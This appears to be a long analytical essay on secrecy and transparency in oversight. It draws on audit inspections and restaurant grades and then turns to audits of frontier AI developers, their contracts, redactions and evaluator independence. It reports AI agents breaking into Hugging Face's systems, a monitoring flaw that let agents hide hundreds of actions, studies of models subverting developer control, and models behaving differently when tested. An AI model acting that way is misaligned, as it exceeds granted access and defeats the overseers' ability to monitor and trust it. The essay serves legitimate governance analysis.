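A few paragraphs from a tax office are not proof of how large companies would respond. A bank or an AI developer has lawyers who will notice that a friendly letter contains no reasons. At most, the evidence supports the claim that opacity causes suspicion mainly when people take it as a sign of unfairness. It is plausible that suspicion then leads to gaming, but this has been poorly tested on firms.

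The same result suggests that overseers could win trust they haven't earned. If sympathy can make a letter seem open, an arbitrary regulator could appear fair by training its staff to be polite. Specific reasons are harder to fake, because a firm can compare them with its own records and with the reasons given to others.

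## Giving inspectors access and publishing what they find

An overseer can gain trust by writing friendlier letters, without checking anything more carefully. Accounting offers evidence on whether oversight also changes what firms do. Some governments refused for years to let US inspectors examine audit firms in their countries, and where inspectors did get in, their reports often came out more than a year later. Researchers can therefore study the changes that followed access separately from those that followed publication.

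### What PCAOB inspectors look at

The PCAOB, the US accounting overseer whose inspection lists KPMG obtained, must inspect every firm that audits a company registered with the US securities regulator, including firms abroad. It inspects firms annually if they have more than 100 such clients and every three years otherwise.

*Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff, 2015) describes how the PCAOB inspects audit firms. The PCAOB tells the firm when it is coming and asks for a list of the firm's audits. Inspectors pick a sample that favours risky audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. They typically criticise auditors for approving accounts without enough evidence, but this criticism doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong.

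Inspectors also examine an audit firm's quality control, such as how it chooses clients, promotes partners and catches its own mistakes. PCAOB staff told Shroff that at several firms, partners lost no pay when a client had to correct accounts they had approved, and that inspectors typically recommended changing this. Nobody could have found that problem by reading the clients' published accounts.

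### Countries that kept inspectors out

Several governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting local auditors, citing national sovereignty. This seems to have worried investors. A 2011 study by Carcello and colleagues, cited by Shroff, found that share prices reacted badly when the PCAOB disclosed its difficulties in the European Union, Switzerland, China and Hong Kong. *The Valuation Impact of PCAOB International Inspections on U.S. Multinational Corporations* counts 16 later announcements, between 2011 and 2017, of agreements with regulators that had prohibited inspections. By 2021, the PCAOB had inspected firms in 53 places outside the United States, according to *PCAOB international inspections*, though it still faced severe limits in China and Hong Kong.

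Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used these refusals to study the effect of access. He examined foreign companies registered with the US securities regulator, where the PCAOB could inspect only some of the auditors. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated reported profits less. He found no observable difference between the two groups of auditors before inspections began. The improvement appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

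The main threat to this conclusion is that governments chose whether to admit inspectors, so the two groups of countries may have differed in other ways. If a recession was worse in the countries that admitted inspectors, for example, auditors there would have had more failing clients to warn about. *Blind Spots*, an early version of the study, adjusts for common economic influences. That adjustment and the similar starting points make this explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

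Two of Lamoreaux's three measures also count the bad news auditors report, on the assumption that better auditors report more. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, checked several common measures against the deficiencies that PCAOB inspectors found in individual audits. Some worked as expected, but audits with a warning about the client's survival tended to have more deficiencies. Aobdia interprets this to mean that auditors use the warning as a disclaimer. An auditor who fears an inspection might therefore issue more warnings to protect himself, without auditing any better. The fall in profit manipulation is harder to explain this way.

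Lamoreaux's comparison mostly concerns the possibility of an inspection, and *Blind Spots* describes access as "akin to the threat of inspection". An actual visit seems to add to the effect. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign clients?*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States. They found that an auditor's first inspection improved its audits of these companies more than the threat of inspection alone did. The PCAOB doesn't inspect those audits, so the auditors seem to have changed how they worked in general, not only on the audits that inspectors might review.

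### More than two years between inspection and report

After an inspection, the audit firm comments on a draft of the report, and PCAOB staff carry out technical and legal reviews. The PCAOB also prioritizes reports on US firms. In Shroff's sample of foreign auditors, the public report came out an average of 863 days after the inspection ended.

He used this delay to separate improvements in the accounts from increases in trust in them. Like Fung and colleagues, he studied companies not registered in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB inspected because of other clients. He matched them with similar companies in the same country and industry whose auditors the PCAOB did not inspect, and compared how each group changed.

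Shroff measured the quality of the accounts by looking at accruals, the part of reported profit that involves money not yet received or paid. Accruals rely partly on managers' estimates, so managers can easily use them to manipulate profit.

| Outcome for the auditor's clients | After the inspection | After publication of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of accruals | Improved | No further change |
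| Long-term debt | About 5% higher (not significant) | 11.5% higher |
| Investment | No change | 10.9% higher |

The accounts improved after the inspection, but companies borrowed and invested more only after the report came out. Shroff concludes that lenders needed to know about the inspection before they would trust the accounts. The increases were small in absolute terms, with debt rising from about 8% to 8.9% of a company's assets and annual investment from 4.6% to 5.1%.

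The result for debt is less clear than it looks in the table. One estimate is statistically significant and the other isn't, but that doesn't mean the difference between them is significant. If they are independent, the t-statistic for the difference is about 1, well below the usual threshold of about 2. For investment, the t-statistic for the difference is at least 2, which is better evidence that publication mattered. Most of the observations came from Japanese companies, though Shroff's conclusions held when he excluded those companies.

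As with any such comparison, the result also depends on the assumption that the two groups would have followed the same path without inspections. They had similar trends beforehand, and different auditors' reports came out at different times, which makes a coincidence less likely.

*PCAOB International Inspections and Audit Quality* (Krishnan, Krishnan and Song, 2017) found a similar sequence among foreign companies also listed in the United States. Abnormal accounting fell after an auditor's first inspection, and the link between companies' accounts and their share prices became stronger after the inspection report came out.

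These studies leave some doubt about whether investors respond to an inspection's findings or to the fact that it took place. The published version of Shroff's study, *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (2019), focuses on auditors whose inspection reports listed no deficiencies. Clients of these auditors raised extra outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and invested an extra 0.5%. But Krishnan and colleagues found no systematic difference between auditors with and without reported deficiencies. If investors mostly care that an inspection took place, an overseer could build trust by disclosing that it had carried one out, even if the inspection was poor.

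Krishnan and colleagues also compared inspections the PCAOB did alone with those it did jointly with a local regulator. Joint inspections reduced abnormal accounting more, but the link between accounting figures and share prices strengthened more after the PCAOB inspected alone. Local inspectors may have helped find problems while making investors less confident that the inspection was independent.

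### How the threat of publication works

In Shroff's study, the accounts did not improve further after the PCAOB published part of its inspection report. The prospect of publication may still have influenced auditors. They knew before the inspectors arrived that part of the report would be public, so they may have improved their work to avoid a bad one. The auditors had known the findings long before the report came out, but lenders could still learn from it.

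Auditors therefore seem to improve somewhat when an inspection becomes possible and further after a visit, perhaps partly because they expect publication. The report itself mainly changes what outsiders do. The PCAOB studies can't show how much of the improvement would remain if every report were secret, because auditors faced inspection and the threat of publication together.

Some audit regulators publish their findings and others don't, so comparing countries can help show whether publication improves audits. Amsterdam Business School's *Auditing the auditors* describes a study of audit regulators around the world. The study found that setting up a regulator improved audit quality, with some evidence that publishing findings and enforcing the rules contributed. Countries that publish may also have stronger oversight in other ways, though the study found that countries seem to choose each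 feature of their regulator independently.

Inspectors think publication matters. Hanlon and Shroff (2022) surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries for *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*. A large majority believed that auditors frequently change their procedures in response to feedback, and they saw avoiding criticism in a public report as one reason. The inspectors were judging the effect of their own work, though some did say that auditors care more about keeping fees low than about improving quality.

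### A year to fix problems in private

The PCAOB at first publishes only the part of each report that describes deficiencies in the audits inspectors examined. It keeps criticism of the firm's quality control confidential for 12 months, and never publishes it if the firm fixes the problem to the PCAOB's satisfaction in that time.

The firm cooperates and fixes problems, and in exchange the PCAOB keeps its criticism private. Suppose a firm's poor system for supervising audits would cost $3 million to fix, and public criticism of it would cost $10 million in lost business. The firm saves $7 million by fixing the system within the year. If the PCAOB published the criticism immediately, the firm would lose the business anyway and have less reason to hurry.

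The bargain is worse at getting firms to fix problems before an inspection. If inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the poor system, a firm that waits expects to spend $1.5 million, half the cost of fixing it now. With immediate publication, waiting would cost an expected $5 million in lost business, so the firm would do better to fix the system before inspectors arrived. The public part of the report partly offsets this weakness, because a poor system is likely to produce poor audits, and the firm can't keep those out of the report by promising to improve.

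Another argument for keeping inspection findings private is that firms may resent public criticism. *A Multi-Method Analysis of the PCAOB's Relationship With the Audit Profession* (Ege, Knechel and colleagues, 2017) describes responsive regulation, a theory that an overseer should try persuasion first and increase penalties only if that fails, because firms may otherwise develop a culture of resentment. In the PCAOB's early years, large audit firms used the response letters in their inspection reports to disagree with it publicly. These letters show that the firms were annoyed, but not that their audits got worse as a result.

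#### What happens when the PCAOB publishes the confidential part

A firm that doesn't fix the problems in time can lose clients. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* studied 158 cases from 2004 to 2012 in which the PCAOB released the confidential part. Among small US firms, the number of problems disclosed affected whether the firm gave up its PCAOB registration, which it needs to audit public companies. Most firms and clients that separated did so within a year of the release.

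The study presents this as evidence that disclosure encourages better auditing. Disclosure could improve auditing overall by driving bad firms out, even if none of them improved. But a firm that already planned to stop auditing public companies had little reason to spend money on fixing its problems, so some of these firms may have ignored the deadline because they were leaving, rather than left because of the publicity.

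The public part of the report can also be costly for small audit firms. The University of Kansas's *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) describes research linking published deficiencies to lawsuits against smaller audit firms, though the link was less clear for the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. Swenson and co-authors' *The association between PCAOB inspection reports and seasoned equity offering discounting* reports that companies sold new shares at a larger discount if the PCAOB had found their small auditor deficient.

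The threat of publication may therefore work best on firms that clients can easily replace. A multinational company that is unhappy with one of the Big Four has few other auditors to choose from. Customers of frontier AI developers also have few alternatives, so a leading developer might lose less business after a bad audit is published than a small accounting firm would.

#### Telling repair from concealment

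An objection to the bargain is that the public can't tell whether a firm fixed its problems. If the confidential part stays secret, the firm may have had no problems, fixed them properly, or persuaded the PCAOB to accept a change that made little difference in practice. Brown, then a PCAOB board member, called for audit firms to disclose more about their quality control, arguing that investors and the public "cannot be assured of accountability for what they don't know".

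Outsiders can still infer from the silence that the PCAOB was satisfied. Companies in Shroff's study didn't borrow significantly more until the years after the report came out. He suggests the delay may be because quality control criticisms stay secret for a year, though companies may also have needed time to arrange loans. He left out companies whose auditors had failed to fix their problems in time, so his results describe what happens when auditors do fix them.

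The value of the silence depends on how strict the PCAOB is, and critics doubt it is strict enough. POGO (2019), a US watchdog group, counted 808 defective audits by the Big Four but only 18 enforcement cases against the firms or their employees. Not every defect deserves a penalty, but big firms seem to have had little reason to fear punishment if they didn't improve.

Even fully public results can be hard to interpret. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that a sharp fall in the Big Four's published deficiencies between 2024 and 2025 was due to chance. The firms might have become better at auditing, or the PCAOB might have become more lenient. To tell which, outsiders would need to know whether inspectors had changed how they chose audits and what they counted as a deficiency.

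An AI auditor could copy the one-year deadline. Brundage and colleagues propose that only a developer's board see the full report. If so, making unrepaired problems public after the deadline would give the board a reason to act on them. Someone independent of the developer would have to decide whether the repairs were good enough, and publishing a short description of each repair would make that decision easier to check. A year may be too long for a dangerous fault in a model the public is already using.

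### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Restaurant grades in Los Angeles County are a more direct test of publication. Inspectors already graded restaurants before 1998, when the county introduced cards that displayed the grade in the window, so any change should mostly come from showing customers the results.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurants' inspection scores rose after hygiene grade cards were introduced and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. Fewer people also went to hospital with food poisoning, and diners switching to cleaner restaurants didn't fully explain the drop. In *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), they reported that chains and restaurants with many repeat customers already had some incentive to stay clean, but the cards still produced a significant improvement.

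Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-analysed the case with more data in 2019 and disputed that the cards had reduced food poisoning. They pointed out that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the cards arrived, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They found similar falls in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

This matters because the hospital figures were the best evidence that kitchens had really become cleaner. The inspection scores came from the same inspectors whose grades had just begun to matter much more to restaurant owners. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the programme began to 83% by 2003. Cleaner kitchens could explain the increase, but so could inspectors becoming reluctant to deny an owner an A over one or two points.

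Some of the new A grades may also come from inspections that restaurants could prepare for. The county made two or three unannounced visits a year, but an owner could request one more. Makofske's work in Las Vegas suggests that kitchens do better when they know an inspector is coming, so a grade from a requested visit is probably too high.

Kang found in *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception* that New York restaurants with an A for cleanliness had higher customer ratings for food, service and even decor, and that the letter mattered more than the inspection score behind it. Cleaner restaurants may also be nicer in other ways, so the grade didn't necessarily cause the higher ratings. But if customers mainly look at the letter, a restaurant just below an A has a strong reason to improve its score slightly, while one that already has an A gains little by becoming cleaner.

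Leslie was cautious about applying the results elsewhere. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that if health insurers received grades, they might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if it measured the wrong things.

An overseer could test for inflated grades by sending a second inspector to a random sample of restaurants without telling her the first grade. Her grade would stay private, so owners would have no reason to argue over it. If the public grades were consistently higher than the private ones, publication would have made the grades less accurate, even if it had also made some kitchens cleaner.

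## What is confidential in audits of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers have had much more choice about who examines them than restaurants, which have to let in hygiene inspectors, or US audit firms, which have to let in the PCAOB. Illinois will be the first US state to require yearly independent audits of these developers, under a law that doesn't start until 2028. For now, outsiders mostly work under contracts that set out what they may see and publish.

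Under these contracts, the developer usually knows who is coming, when, and what they will examine, while the public learns much less. By contrast, restaurant inspectors and tax offices sometimes keep their plans from the firm, so the older evidence on secrecy applies only partly to current AI audits.

The table compares the Illinois law with a voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, and with contracts that OpenAI announced that November.

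| | Illinois audits, from 2028 | White House accord | OpenAI's November contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer, within rules on conflicts of interest | The developer, by default | OpenAI |
| What may the auditor see? | Internal controls and governance | Not specified | Agreed models, records and staff |
| What does the developer know beforehand? | The legal requirements and the yearly cycle | Not specified | The topics, the dates and usually the evaluators' names |
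| What may the public read? | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing guaranteed | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |

### What the laws require

The Illinois law, SB 315, requires audits of companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the law firm Cooley, each company must hire an independent third party every year to judge whether it has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and identify any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

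Like the PCAOB's split reports, this gives officials more information than the public gets. If officials receive the full text, as Cooley's description implies, they can compare it with the published version and notice redactions that protect only the company's reputation.

Auditors judge each developer partly against a safety framework that the developer writes itself, under headings the law prescribes, and then has to follow. A company that promises little can pass its audit more easily than one that promises a lot. A clean report shows that a developer kept its promises, but readers still need to look at what those promises were.

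The law firm Cooley warns developers that an audit report may direct regulators to unresolved risks or gaps between written policy and practice. Audits are largely meant to expose such gaps. Cooley also advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. A developer could try to use privilege to withhold bad news from an auditor, who might never learn what was missing, though Cooley doesn't recommend doing so.

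California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit. Under the California Act, developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services incident reports and summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and both are exempt from public records requests. When developers redact documents they have to publish, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

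In 2026, California also began to regulate evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which provides for standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. He asked a group of experts to report in November on whether the most powerful developers should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

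Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to source code. It must state the purpose and reasons when it asks for access, so the developer learns roughly what the Commission is looking for. Article 78 obliges officials and experts to protect trade secrets. The developer could therefore know a fair amount about an evaluation while everyone else learns almost nothing.

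The White House accord covers more of the leading companies, but it is not binding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, agreeing to monitor their models, have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and report to an independent committee of the board. The National Law Review points out that the accord does not set qualifications for auditors, define independence or require anyone to publish the results, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed its audit.

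The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require independent audits of the largest developers. An outside organisation would have to determine whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI supported the audit requirement without endorsing the rest of the bill. Lawmakers were still calling for a committee vote that autumn.

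### What developers write into contracts

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduced parts of the agreements that evaluators signed before testing its models. Evaluators could use their work for research but needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing it. The confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the agreement, so evaluators also needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers what kinds of information they had to withhold.

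OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it pointed to several assessments that evaluators had published after review, including METR's report on GPT-5. Those examples show that evaluators could get approval to publish, but they don't show how often evaluators dropped or softened a finding, because the public can't see redactions made under such terms.

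Pressure for deeper access grew in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face and other organisations. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" too.

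By then, OpenAI had tried a version of this with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and whether humans could lose control of them, and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept its devices in the building.

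The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October that the two groups of evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. The summary still included unfavorable findings, such as a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

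On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' internal workings.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it may see | What it may publish |
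|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Relevant code, data, training results and unfinished versions of models | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unfinished versions of the model, and training and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
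| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

The terms differ even among these four. Transluce can run some of its own tests, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. Both can therefore examine some things that OpenAI did not anticipate.

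Evaluators can keep more from the developer by designing tests that it never sees. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers describing an evaluation in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". But it is hard to conceal much about an investigation that requires access to the company's records, laptops and staff.

### How far this is from employee-like access

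Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has selected, though it can suggest others. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it looked bad.

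None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She told NPR that conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An evaluator allowed to see only what it requests can miss problems that nobody thought to include in the scope, and messages between colleagues can reveal them.

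OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but Altman's pledge did not describe one. A more specific criticism, from the newsletter thezvi, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such a check would be central to a frontier AI audit as Brundage and colleagues define it, so the agreements are closer to specialised evaluations.

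Access is also of little use to auditors without enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an earlier investigation, in which two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit examined the Hugging Face attack. They had two days on site at first and six in total. Because there was so much material to read, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and reported that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones is not a neutral source, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the researchers disclosed this limitation themselves.

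Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale that would help readers judge such limits. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditor depends heavily on information from the company.
- AAL-2 and AAL-3 give the auditor progressively deeper access and rely less on the company's word.
- AAL-4 is continuous verification, designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

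OpenAI's November agreements seem to belong near the bottom of this scale. They give evaluators some unusually sensitive material, such as models' raw reasoning, but they are short and OpenAI controls much of the evidence. Evaluators working this way can catch the company's honest mistakes but would have a much harder time detecting deliberate concealment.

### What redaction did to METR's report on Anthropic

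In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic was improving its AI models and how much AI contributed to that improvement. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. According to Scripps News, METR concluded that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. It found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

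Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. Readers learned the headline figure and METR's guess that AI assistance explained much of the increase, but had less information to check either one. This matters because METR's own team disagreed on some points, and METR warned that the increase might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, or that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

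Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them by arguing that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. His second argument is better than the usual appeal to trade secrets because it concerns harm to the public. But a company protecting its lead would withhold the same information, so an outsider can't tell which motive decided a particular cut.

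The report still disclosed METR's conclusion that the public version of a risk report Anthropic issued in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR had read both the public and private versions, and no one who read only the public one could have discovered the understatement. An evaluator who sees confidential evidence can warn people that a published account is misleading, even if it can't explain in detail why.

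Anthropic allowed that criticism to be published, which is some evidence that its redactions did not simply remove unwelcome findings. But McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so most of the report was a weak test of whether the company would tolerate unwelcome findings. He said the work was separate from Anthropic's promised embedded evaluators, whose contracts may have different terms.

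### Telling readers that something is missing

Apollo Research's contract with OpenAI has different redaction terms from the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affected its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the agreement. Transluce has a similar right.

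A made-up example shows why the right to mention redactions matters. Suppose that 20 of 100 audits find a serious problem, and developers remove half of these findings. Another 20 audits find nothing serious but contain trade secrets that developers legitimately cut. If evaluators can't mention redactions, the public sees 90 reports without a serious finding and can't tell which 10 of them (11%) hide one.

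Now suppose evaluators can say when redactions affected their conclusions. Of the 90 reports, 60 have no such notice, and readers can trust them. The other 30 have one, and 10 of those hide a serious problem. Readers know which reports to doubt, so a developer with only trade secrets to protect has a reason to redact as little as possible and avoid a notice.

The right is less useful for models that OpenAI has not released. Transluce will examine at least one of these but cannot publish results about it. Outsiders can test released models themselves, so the contract restricts publication most where the public has no other source of information. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, as Brundage and colleagues propose. The committee can press the company to act, but the public will not know whether it did.

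Transluce can appeal against redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the same committee. A company can't judge neutrally whether it is objecting to protect secrets or to avoid embarrassment. In a Financial Express column, an investor suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold, and that the public version should record the evaluator's conclusion and any material disagreement. That seems sensible, provided the developer doesn't choose the reviewer.

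### Conversations with staff, and three dismissals

Employees know things that documents omit, but Apollo Research's contract with OpenAI restricts its use of what they share. Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the contract calls attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

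Attestation protects readers from office gossip and OpenAI from one employee's misunderstanding, but it can also expose sources. To request confirmation, Apollo must tell OpenAI what it has heard, and in a small team the company may be able to guess who said it. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who fears trouble at work would therefore have good reason to stay quiet.

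Employees had recent reason to wonder about this. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company denied punishing them for raising concerns, and said it agreed with their safety recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

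The three disputed this. Balesni called the dismissals pretextual and wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote in their letter that they had spoken to outsiders in coordination with executives and board members. They also wrote that when Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email, she reported it to an executive.

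Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the case shows that working closely with evaluators creates a real risk of leaks. If the employees' account is accurate, the company punished people for the openness it had publicly promised. The three said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but nobody has published a survey or other measure of this.

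The theory that opacity breeds suspicion is about a firm and its overseer, but this dispute is between a firm and its employees. The employees distrust their employer, which in turn distrusts how they dealt with evaluators. Wang's warning to colleagues that they could be next "without being told why" does resemble the theory, since a firm might object to an unexplained fine in much the same way.

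### Reasons for keeping findings secret

Security is the most convincing reason for secrecy. In their pilot, METR and Redwood found a way for agents to evade monitoring, and publishing instructions before OpenAI had fixed the flaw could have helped people or agents exploit it. A short delay is usually enough, because once the company has fixed a flaw, security is a much weaker reason to hide that the flaw existed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for its evaluators in September include time to fix a finding before publication.

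Trade secrets are harder to protect with a delay, because a training method may stay valuable for years. AI companies worry that evaluators working inside them could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters. Under one excerpt from OpenAI's 2025 contracts, most information stops being confidential after two years, but trade secrets are protected for as long as they remain secret. Even so, an evaluator can often leave out how a method works and still publish how risky it found the result, which is roughly what METR did with Anthropic.

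Bank supervisors say they keep their reports private to encourage candour, and AI developers might make the same argument. Engineers may speak more freely if their words won't appear in the press. But under OpenAI's terms, the company can choose who speaks and may learn what they said, so the secrecy protects employees only from the public. An employee who knows something awkward about a safety test probably worries more about how a manager will react than about press coverage.

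Litigation gives companies another reason for confidentiality, though they seldom cite it. Cooley warns that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI, alleging some 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", in the same week that the company announced its new evaluators. A developer facing such a lawsuit has a strong incentive to limit what evaluators write down, whether or not publication would harm anyone else.

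These reasons justify withholding some details for a time, but they do little to justify hiding that a redaction took place. The METR and Redwood pilot allowed both. The two groups said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations, and Apollo and Transluce obtained better terms on this point a few weeks later.

### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and payment does not depend on the results, but some decline it. Transluce is taking no money for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs. METR is funded by donations, but it accepts access to models and free use of them from AI companies, and it also uses this access for its own research.

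Access may give a developer more influence over evaluators than money does. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's new evaluator laws, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." An evaluator without access to the most advanced models would soon have little to evaluate, so even an unpaid one may hesitate to publish something that could lead a developer to refuse it access in the future.

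Paid auditors also have a familiar conflict of interest. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to another. Agencies that gave in won business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival.

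The deterrence condition for factories applies to auditors too. Suppose an auditor expects $10 million of future work from a developer, and a harsh report would lower the auditor's chance of getting that work by 30 percentage points. Honesty would then cost the auditor $3 million on average. Suppose a lenient report would carry a 5% chance that the failure is discovered. Scholl notes that FTX's accountants paid a $745,000 fine after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. A 5% chance of a fine that size would cost the auditor about $37,000 on average. The fine would have to be $60 million to match the cost of honesty.

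The example leaves out conscience and reputation, which can matter a great deal. Clients abandoned Arthur Andersen after its audits of the energy company Enron, and METR has published unwelcome findings about companies it depends on for access. But an auditor's reputation suffers only if someone discovers the failure. Redaction makes the payment problem worse because the public is less likely to discover a failure when it can read less of the audit.

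Random assignment of auditors would stop developers from shopping around for one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition meant to improve auditors, though his own argument implies that without random assignment they would compete to be quick and cheap. Caroline Siegel-Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that companies and governments pool the money that pays evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed this idea.

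A pooled fund would address the problem of the fee, but the developer would still choose whom to invite. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter that goes further, asking companies to admit several evaluation groups, give each the same access as their own safety staff, and grant each full editorial control over what it publishes. If one group went easy on a developer, another might report what it had left out. This protection would work only if the developer could not drop the group it liked least, and at present the developer alone decides whom to invite back.

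## Gaming of AI evaluations by developers and by models

Even an evaluator with full access and no fear of losing it can publish a misleading result if the developer or the model games the test. A developer can train its model on a known test, or test many versions of the model and report only the best score. The model can also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

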